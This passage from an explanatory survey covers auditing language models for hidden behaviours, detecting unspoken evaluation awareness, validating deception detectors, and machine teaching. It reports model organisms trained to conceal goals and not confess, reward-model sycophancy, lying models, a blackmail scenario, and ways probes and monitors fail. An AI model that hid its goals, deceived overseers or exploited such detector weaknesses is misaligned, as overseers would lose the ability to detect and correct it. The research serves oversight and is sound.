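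The overall 58.0% is about the same as Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter achieved, but results differed widely between models. Having the model continue plain text worked 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups that had learned their behaviour from documents. This leaves an average of about 31% for the models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them, which an ordinary model might not do.

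The usefulness of tools that read or alter activations also depended on how the models had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

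Sometimes a single clue was enough for an agent to identify a model's behaviour. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which an agent using ordinary chat rarely found. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

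More often, the agents failed to use the evidence available to them. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text but had no helper, they never tried it. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Some agents had the right evidence but misread it. For example, Petri's summaries directly described one behaviour, becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

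A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, so these results depend on Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as on the tools. Some of the models may also be poor targets because they seldom show the behaviour the investigator is looking for. *AuditBench* reports that every Llama model shows its behaviour more strongly than the original. But when *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B, only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen did.

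### From a list of habits to the goal behind them

An agent succeeds on AuditBench by naming a behaviour, but this would not be enough for the model that tries to please reward models. An investigator could list dozens of its habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and staying silent about doctors, without discovering what connects them, and the list would not predict what the model does in a situation nobody has tried.

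Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore scored separately which habits an agent found and whether it identified their root cause. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different combinations of other tools, including a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in words), a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. The team trained both autoencoders on general text that did not mention the Oxford study.

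Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations that identified it as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions even named the Oxford study. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some information about the study. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

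The autoencoder also raised the success rate when the agents could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the data from the first stage, where a query for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. When they had all the data, they seemed to assume that a bad goal must come from later training, and spent most of their time searching the data from that training. The sparse autoencoder, by contrast, did not reliably help in any condition.

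The natural language autoencoder helped the agents connect a habit they had already noticed to the idea of reward-model bias, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

However, finding the root cause in this sense is not the same as finding the goal. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented feature of reward models. A model could know this without trying to please anyone. It might, for example, have learned from the documents how a model like itself behaves, and be imitating that behavior.

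To show that a goal explains the habits, an investigator needs situations where the rival explanations predict different behaviour, like the trip with two near-misses in the car example. Five of the 52 biases provide one such test, because the makers never trained the model to act on them. Another would be to tell the model that reward models now penalise chocolate. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming the model believes what it is told.

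| Explanation | Acts on the five untrained biases? | Stops adding chocolate? |
|---|---|---|
| It has 47 separate habits | No | No |
| It behaves as the documents describe | Yes | No |
| It tries to please reward models | Yes | Yes |

The odd-number experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 used similar logic. When the researchers edited the model's activations to represent a penalty instead of a reward, it changed its answer. A fixed habit of giving even numbers would not explain that change. Editing activations has an advantage over telling the model something new, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what it is told.

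## Checking what was recovered when the true belief is unknown

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a latent belief, and it shows why elicitation is hard to check. Developers want to know how often models recognise tests, because a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements by the UK AI Security Institute that changed in opposite directions between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned an evaluation unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

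Neither figure gives the share of tests that the model recognised while it was working. A follow-up question may lead it to notice clues it had overlooked, and the model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Knowing whether a conversation came from a test or a real user doesn't show what the model believed either. Some ordinary users try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which the model may mistake for a test, and it may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

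When researchers don't know what a model believes, they can implant a belief and see whether their method finds it, change something that should change the belief and see whether the result changes, or compare methods that make different mistakes. Implanting a belief is the strongest check because researchers know roughly what the method should find.

### A model that marks its own belief

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism whose belief varies from one conversation to the next. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training on edited examples taught the model not to mention evaluations or the sign in its reasoning, while still using the sign in its answers. In the main tests, the system prompt told the model that it was an X100.

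The sign responds to what the model has reason to believe. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 14.8% of answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' messages. The WildChat rate rose to 62.1% when the system prompt said that the conversation was an evaluation, and the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison when the prompt said that it was not.

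But the sign seems to track only one kind of suspicion. It was more common on prompts where the original model had said that the question looked like a test item, and slightly less common where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model expressed such a suspicion 14% of the time, while the organism used the sign in only 5% of answers. A missing sign is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

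The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, an activation oracle, and 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates an activation into the words it makes more likely. They built all of them on the original model, so none of the methods had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model starts to reason. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are prompt sets for studying evaluation awareness.

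| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked on all four, and these figures are probably too high because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the scores. The BBH row means little because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

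When the researchers applied the probes later in the reasoning, the scores on WildChat and Triggers fell to near chance. This suggests that the methods' weak results weren't caused by taking the readings too early, even though a model could recognise a test halfway through its reasoning.

Steering a model successfully with a probe direction doesn't show that the direction can detect a belief. One direction did no better than chance at detecting the belief on WildChat (AUROC 0.48). But the sign of the belief appeared in 37.5% of answers when the researchers added this direction to the model's activations, and in 0.9% when they subtracted it.

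### How an implanted belief differs from a natural one

Implanted beliefs can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few words of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An investigating agent given this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended belief less well.

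Beliefs trained into a model organism can also be unusually hard to find. Researchers may have trained the organism not to confess, as in *AuditBench*, while an ordinary model may have had no such training. Or the belief may be missing because the training meant to instill it didn't work.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this last possibility. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in loosely related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it the same way it represents true statements. For example, a model that really believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven.

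Fine-tuning on invented documents often produced beliefs that passed these tests, but not when the claim was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Putting a false claim in the system prompt worked less well. The model used the claim, and an ordinary truth probe classified it as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. An overseer who relied on the probe alone would have greatly overestimated how firmly the model held the belief.

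In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false across all of them. The probes identified most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. Even where the probes succeeded, the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false facts, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that difference.

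A detector's score on a model organism thus depends partly on how well the belief was implanted. Researchers need evidence, independent of the detector, that the organism acts on the belief.

### Changing what the model ought to believe

An overseer studying an ordinary model can't implant the belief beforehand, but can make it more or less likely and check whether the reading changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested, using their natural language autoencoder.

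They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description of the activation at each. A grader model then looked for descriptions that referred to a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but "careful evaluation of multiple sources" did not. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of its 50 descriptions qualified. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

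Under the any-of-50 rule, one wrong description is enough to flag a transcript, so even a low error rate matters. If 1% of the descriptions from ordinary conversations wrongly qualified, independently of one another, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of ordinary transcripts. So 97% agreement would not be enough on its own, and the researchers needed to run the whole procedure on ordinary conversations.

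They ran it on 50 internal coding sessions and flagged 2, or 4%, which they treated as a rough noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tried, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. This is what one would expect if the descriptions reveal unspoken suspicion, but the noise level is uncertain. If the true rate in coding sessions were 10%, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer flags about 11% of the time. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so the measure may sometimes respond to that topic even when the model doesn't suspect a test.

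The researchers next computed a steering vector by comparing the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested with those on a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verbalizer that reads activations containing an added "testing" vector may describe the vector whether or not the model has come to believe it is being tested. The section-sign experiment avoids this problem because it measured the model's behavior.

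The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The blackmail test, in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, was an exception to this pattern. The model mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. Part of the gap arose because fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the method also missed suspicion at tokens right next to the model's own statement that it might be in a test.

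Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore claim only that a higher rate indicates more suspicion of a test. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test in 20% of cases. They still prefer the measure to a follow-up question, partly because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

Making a prompt more realistic usually changes its format too, and a detector may respond to the format alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from users' messages. When a language model rewrote the users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations, but it classified none of the test items written as casual conversation as evaluations.

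Training on all four combinations of purpose and format cut the 94.5% to 7.2% and raised detection of conversational test items from 0% to 100%. But the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise the collections. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, though nobody knows whether Llama recognised those as tests. A convincing experiment would change the belief while keeping the format fixed, and separately change the format while keeping the belief fixed.

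### What a second method adds

Agreement between methods is the weakest of the three checks, but often the only one available for a single transcript. It is needed because lies are probably rare, so most of a single detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 4% of honest transcripts. It flags 90 of the 100 lies and 396 of the 9,900 honest transcripts, so only 18.5% of its flags are correct.

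If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, applying it to the 486 flagged transcripts keeps 81 of the lies and about 16 of the honest transcripts. About 84% of the remaining flags are then correct. But the two detectors together miss 19 lies, while the first alone missed 10.

The gain from a second detector depends almost entirely on whether its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the second detector still flags 81 lies but also flags half of the 396 honest transcripts that the first one wrongly flagged, only 29% of the transcripts flagged by both are lies. If it repeats every mistake and catches the same lies as the first, the figure stays at 18.5%.

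Two readers trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes. Devbunova tested probes from five layers of the network, all trained on the same benchmark questions and chat messages. On the rewritten messages, each probe was wrong between 94.3% and 94.6% of the time. An overseer who took a vote among the five would have been confidently wrong. Using a different type of reader may not help if its training examples have the same flaw. An activation oracle and a verbalizer may also share weaknesses because both usually start as copies of the model they examine.

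Overseers can measure how much two detectors' mistakes overlap if they have enough transcripts they know are honest. In 1,000 of these, two independent detectors that each have a 4% error rate would both be wrong on one or two transcripts. If they shared half their mistakes, they would both be wrong on about 20.

A second method is most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence. For example, a verbalizer can invent themes when it describes a model's activations, but its descriptions can be checked against the training data, which it can't affect. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before it replied. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after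 the researchers changed this to champagne. They suspected that the model had learned from faulty training examples to guess a user's "real" native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

### The critics' case and the replies

The detector in the arithmetic caught 90% of lies, but measuring that rate would require transcripts with trustworthy labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such transcripts don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher must already know the model's beliefs and goals, which the detector was supposed to reveal.

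One illustration is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The same question applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one MASK scenario, a secret agent has to tell the President whether documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but wrote its reply as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark's rules count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. Suppose 30 of 100 labelled lies are fiction. A detector that caught every genuine lie and ignored the fiction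 would score 70%, while one that couldn't distinguish the two could score 100%.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk out of the claim, though it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

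Hollinsworth and colleagues reply by setting intent aside and looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept that a model believes something if any one of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model says it when the researchers remove an incentive to say the opposite.
- The model has done well on training data that it could not have learned without absorbing the fact.

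This removes the need to know what the model wants, but we still have to know what it believes. Evidence in the conversation is the safest way to establish a belief, though it can't help with a hidden goal. Removing an incentive works only if the belief stays the same, and the Qwen case shows that changing the prompt may alter it. Training doesn't guarantee what the model believes either, as the model with two views of gravity shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their approach avoids many of the problems but not all.

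Their best answer is the test in which the same denial is a lie from one model organism and honest from another. On one such pair, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a preset threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is hard to explain unless the activations contain information about the goal that the words do not. But if 1% of denials were lies, only 24% of flags would be correct at these rates.

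A detector of knowing falsehoods also has limits that validation can't remove. It isn't meant to catch statements that are true but misleading. The probes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) detected a model trained as a "liar" 96% to 100% of the time, but they measure whether a model believes it is being honest, so they can miss one that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right.

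Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. They object that nobody can currently show this, and that developers would need such evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's reading. They see some promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words, although those cases are also hard to label.

### What a report of successful elicitation should state

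A report that claims to have recovered a model's belief or goal should state:

- the exact belief or goal, the prompts under which it appeared, and the point in the response where the method read it;
- what the model does that the belief or goal explains, measured without the elicitation method;
- how the method performed on organisms that have the belief and on matched ones that don't, with details of how the researchers trained them;
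- which changes moved the reading, and which changes of format or topic left it alone;
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary transcripts, the number of transcripts behind it, and the share of flags that would be correct at a realistic base rate;
- how many layers, prompts and versions of the method the researchers tried before choosing the one they report;
- which other methods agree, and what training data, labels or weights they share with the first.

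## Teaching a learner whose starting beliefs you have misjudged

An overseer who finds out what a model believes will often want to change that belief. In the kidney example, the model's prior was 2% instead of the 10% the overseer assumed, so the chart raised its estimate to only about 6%. An overseer who knows about the 2% can add a second, independent test result as strong as the chart. This raises the estimate to about 16%, above the 10% threshold, so the model orders the test.

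Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer can teach it to a learner with as few examples as possible. The best examples depend on what the learner already believes, because an example that corrects a mistake the learner would never make is wasted. Most of the theory assumes that the teacher knows the learner exactly. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner.

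### A learner with three hypotheses

Their learner chooses among a finite list of hypotheses, such as rules for telling moths from butterflies. It starts with a score Q₀(h) for each hypothesis h, which is its prior. After a set of examples S, the score is

Q(h | S) = Q₀(h) · (1 − η)ⁿ,

where n is the number of examples in S that h gets wrong and η is the learning rate, a number above 0 and at most 1. Each example thus shrinks the score of every hypothesis it contradicts and leaves the others alone. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score. If η = 1, a single counterexample eliminates a hypothesis for good.

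Suppose there are three hypotheses, the target and two wrong ones, A and B. Each example contradicts one wrong hypothesis and, with η = 0.9, cuts that hypothesis's score to a tenth. The learner strongly favours A from the start, but the teacher assumes equal priors. The teacher gives one example against A and one against B, and expects the learner to choose the target 83% of the time.

| | Target | A | B | Chance of choosing the target |
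|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher expects after two examples | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 83% |
| The learner's real prior | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5% |
| After one example against A and one against B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 34% |
| After two more examples against A | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 89% |

The example against B barely helped this learner. If the teacher had used both of the first two examples against A, the learner would have reached 46% instead of 34%.

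### Which mistakes about the learner matter

Devidze and colleagues prove that a wrong prior does limited harm. Suppose the teacher's figure for every hypothesis is between (1 − δ₁) and (1 + δ₂) times the learner's real prior, and the teacher aims for an error of at most ε. Then the learner's actual error is at most

ε · (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

This limit can still be high. In the example, the teacher's estimate is 6.7 times the real prior for the target and 0.37 times the real prior for A, so the learner's error could be up to 18 times what the teacher intended. A teacher who aimed for an error of 5% could be sure only that it would stay below 90%. But this factor doesn't grow as the lesson gets longer, so the teacher can offset it with more examples. If each example against a wrong hypothesis divides that hypothesis's score by ten, two extra examples against each one are more than enough.

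The effect of misjudging the learning rate grows with every example. Suppose the priors really are equal, but each example cuts a score by only 5% instead of 90%. After the two-example lesson, the chance of choosing the target is 1/(1 + 0.95 + 0.95), which is again 34%. But to reach 83%, this learner needs 90 examples instead of 2, with 45 against each wrong hypothesis.

Devidze and colleagues prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the learning rate can, in some problems, leave the learner wrong at least half the time. They also tested simulated learners on 160 labelled pictures of moths and butterflies, with 67 hypotheses and a real learning rate of 0.5. Teaching still worked when the teacher's estimates of the learner's priors were off by as much as 80%. Overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the lesson extremely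 long. Most of the harm seemed to come from stopping at the wrong time rather than from choosing poor examples.

A teacher can also be wrong about the task. If the teacher has labels for only a random sample of cases, the learner's error stays low, but the lesson may be longer because the most useful cases are missing. Devidze and colleagues describe a problem where two well-placed examples are enough, but a teacher without those two needs six.

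A learner that describes the cases with different features from the teacher's is harder to teach, because the teacher may be wrong about which hypotheses an example contradicts. The guarantees are weaker here and require that small differences in the features change few of the labels. This condition held for the moths and butterflies but is much less certain for the vault, where the predictor may track what occupies each point in space while the overseer thinks in terms of diamonds and thieves.

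### Teaching and testing in turns

Devidze and colleagues suggest that the teacher should decide when to stop by measuring the learner's real progress. But a single score does not show what went wrong. After two examples, the learner with the lopsided prior and the slow learner both choose the target 34% of the time, but the first chooses A 62% of the time and B 3%, while the second chooses each 33% of the time. Two more examples against A raise the first learner's choice of the target to 89%, but the second's only to 36%.

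An overseer can combine these ideas in a procedure:

1. Write down the assumed learner, including the hypotheses it may hold, its prior for each, and how far one example should move it.
2. Query the learner before teaching it, either by asking for its prior or by inferring the prior from its predictions, and correct the assumed figures.
3. Give an example against the wrong hypothesis that now has the highest score.
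4. Test the learner on new cases where the hypotheses give different answers, and compare the results with what the assumed learner would have done.
5. If the learner moved less than expected, lower the assumed learning rate. If it gives answers that no listed hypothesis explains, add a hypothesis to the list.
6. Return to step 3, and stop only when the learner itself passes the tests.

In the three-hypothesis case, querying the learner first would have kept the teacher from stopping after two examples. It would not have let the teacher use fewer examples overall, because no set of three gets this learner to 89%.

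A learner's questions can serve some of the same purposes as tests. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulated three groups of 30 students who could observe different features of a concept. Some teachers stopped before every student had identified the concept, and students' questions then enabled the rest to identify it. Continuing to teach also worked, but once the teacher had enough experience of the groups, combining adaptive teaching with students' questions took fewer steps on average.

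Questions can also reveal what the learner believes. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) gives the example of a car website that shows customers two cars and asks which they prefer. If the site keeps comparing cheap used cars, it probably believes that the customer wants one. In the paper's simulation, the teacher inferred the site's belief by finding the one that would make its questions most informative. After five questions, the teacher found that the belief was false and responded by comparing the car the site thought the customer wanted with the one the customer did want. A teacher that ignored the questions compared two cars that were both close to what the customer wanted, which did less to address the site's mistake.

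### Inferring the learner from its behaviour

A teacher can also work out what a learner needs by watching it act, as the simulated teachers do in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023). (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want.) The learner wants to open one of four coloured doors and must find the matching key. It can see either a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 area in front of it, or the whole grid. The teacher doesn't know which door the learner wants to open or how much it can see. It watches the learner in a small grid, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination of goal and field of view, then chooses a demonstration to show the learner in a larger grid.

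The score for a demonstration is the reward the learner then earns minus a penalty that grows with the demonstration's length. One teacher had an exact model of how learners with each goal and view behave. Another had a rough model, which assumed that a learner heads almost straight for an object once it knows where the object is, and otherwise moves at random. The table compares these two with a teacher that knew everything about the learner and one that chose the best demonstration for the average learner. Each cell gives two average scores, the first after the teachers had watched a full episode and the second after they had watched only ten actions.

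| Teacher | Learner sees 3 × 3 | Learner sees 5 × 5 | Learner sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's goal and view | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Infers them with an exact model | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Infers them with a rough model | 0.54 / −0.03 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| Teaches the average learner | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

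Even the rough model was much better than no model of the individual learner after a full episode, but after ten actions it was worse than none for every type of learner. An overseer with little evidence and a crude theory of the trained model may therefore do better with a lesson that suits many possible learners.

In one case, a learner with a 3 × 3 view was looking for the purple key and passed near the yellow one while exploring. The teacher with the rough model concluded that the learner wanted the yellow key and could see the whole grid. The teacher with the exact model avoided this mistake because such a learner would have taken a different path. Overestimating the learner's view is particularly harmful because a learner that can see everything succeeds after any demonstration, so the teacher has no reason to spend extra effort on an informative one.

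Even an exact model can't help a teacher tell two learners apart if they behave identically. Grislain and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with a toy that has 20 buttons, three of which play music. Some learners started out believing that exactly three buttons were musical, while others had no idea how many were. When the two kinds pressed the same buttons, as sometimes happened, the teacher could do no better than a 50:50 guess about which kind it was teaching.

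Each button the teacher shows lowers the score by 0.03, so showing the three musical ones lowers it by 0.09 and showing all 20 lowers it by 0.60. A learner that expects three musical buttons knows everything it needs after seeing those three. A learner without that prior presses a button at random unless it is certain about all 20, so after seeing three it has a 15% chance of getting music. If the two learners are equally likely, showing three buttons has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.09, or about 0.49, compared with 0.40 for showing all 20. The teacher therefore shows three, which is a poor lesson for the learner without the prior. It could have told the two learners apart by giving them a toy with a different number of musical buttons.

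### Learners that point out what is unclear

A learner may be better able than its teacher to notice what the lessons have left out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A person giving a demonstration may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

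In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of β and θ appears, so demonstrations from someone who didn't care (θ = 0) look the same as demonstrations from someone who wasn't attending (β = 0).

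To find features that may have this problem, the robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a demonstrator does or does not attend to it. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When learning, it gives the features it asked about more weight in the new demonstrations and less in the earlier ones. In simulations, this generally recovered the person's preferences faster than asking about features at random.

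Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot. On a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, three extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average when the robot had named the unclear feature. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far.

But the demonstrations themselves may not have been much better. Without the special weighting, those that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what the person had been attending to, which the robot could assume only because it had asked. The study didn't test whether the robot could find the unclear feature in real people's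 demonstrations, because the researchers made sure it always named the right one. The participants did not find the task significantly easier with an explanation, and only five of the 12 preferred getting one.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A learner can also be wrong about its teacher. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal person, who simply does the task, with a pedagogic person, who acts to show the robot what matters. They call a robot literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

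Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal person chooses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. The robot sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed. But if the person was only walking to work, that certainty is unjustified, and the grass may be allowed after all.

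Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as bad as the opposite one in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is working with therefore risks less by being literal.

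They tested this on demonstrations that 60 people gave on a grid with tiles in three colours, where each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some of the people knew that a learner would see their demonstration. Even with these people, the literal robot identified the safe colours at least as accurately as the pedagogic one. Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't do so consistently. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. But simulations suggested that this inconsistency did not explain the whole result.

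Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model of people that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The new model predicted people's actions much better, but the robot was no better at inferring which tiles were safe. They also constructed an example with nine observed actions in which one model of a person predicts the actions four times as well as another but is worse at identifying the person's goals. The better predictor is more accurate on actions that already reveal the goal and less accurate on the ambiguous ones.

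Allowing for both kinds of teacher can still help in other settings. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that choose their own questions, such as a system that suggests an item and asks whether the user likes it. A user who plans ahead may say yes to a poor suggestion to steer the system toward a good item close to it. A system that takes the answer literally learns something false about the suggested item. The paper introduces a learner that estimates how likely each answer is to be literal or planned. In simulations and a user study, learning improved when the learner had a model of the teacher.

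A model may learn unintended lessons from accidental features of its training examples. If no example happens to show a kidney test for a young patient, a model that assumes its examples were chosen carefully may conclude that young patients should not be tested. The overseer can reduce this risk by checking what the examples leave out, or by telling the model how they were chosen.

### What carries over to language models

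The lesson applies here too, because it requires only that the learner has a prior and updates on evidence. The same examples can affect different models differently, and measuring the effect is more reliable than predicting it. An overseer can ask the kidney model for its estimate before and after each new piece of evidence without knowing how the model works.

The guarantees do not carry over so easily to language models. They come from work on learners with 67 hypotheses or eight possible reward functions, and nobody can list the hypotheses a language model might hold. A language model also has no single learning rate. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, plausible false claims were easier to implant than absurd ones, and training implanted them more firmly than a system prompt did. How far an example moves a model therefore depends on the claim and on how the overseer presents it. Mistakes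 about the learning rate do the most damage in Devidze and colleagues' analysis, so an overseer should measure it separately for each kind of lesson.

Fine-tuning can also change beliefs and habits that a lesson was not about, so the tests after each lesson should cover some of these too. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to call sincerely believed answers false, it mostly lost the ability to admit hidden objectives. In Devidze and colleagues' model, by contrast, an example never affects the score of a hypothesis that agrees with it.

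A language model may also learn to give the answer its teacher wants without changing the estimate it acts on. The kidney model might state a prior of 10% but keep making decisions that fit a prior of 2%. To detect this mismatch, the overseer has to test the model's decisions as well as its statements.

### When the model teaches the overseer

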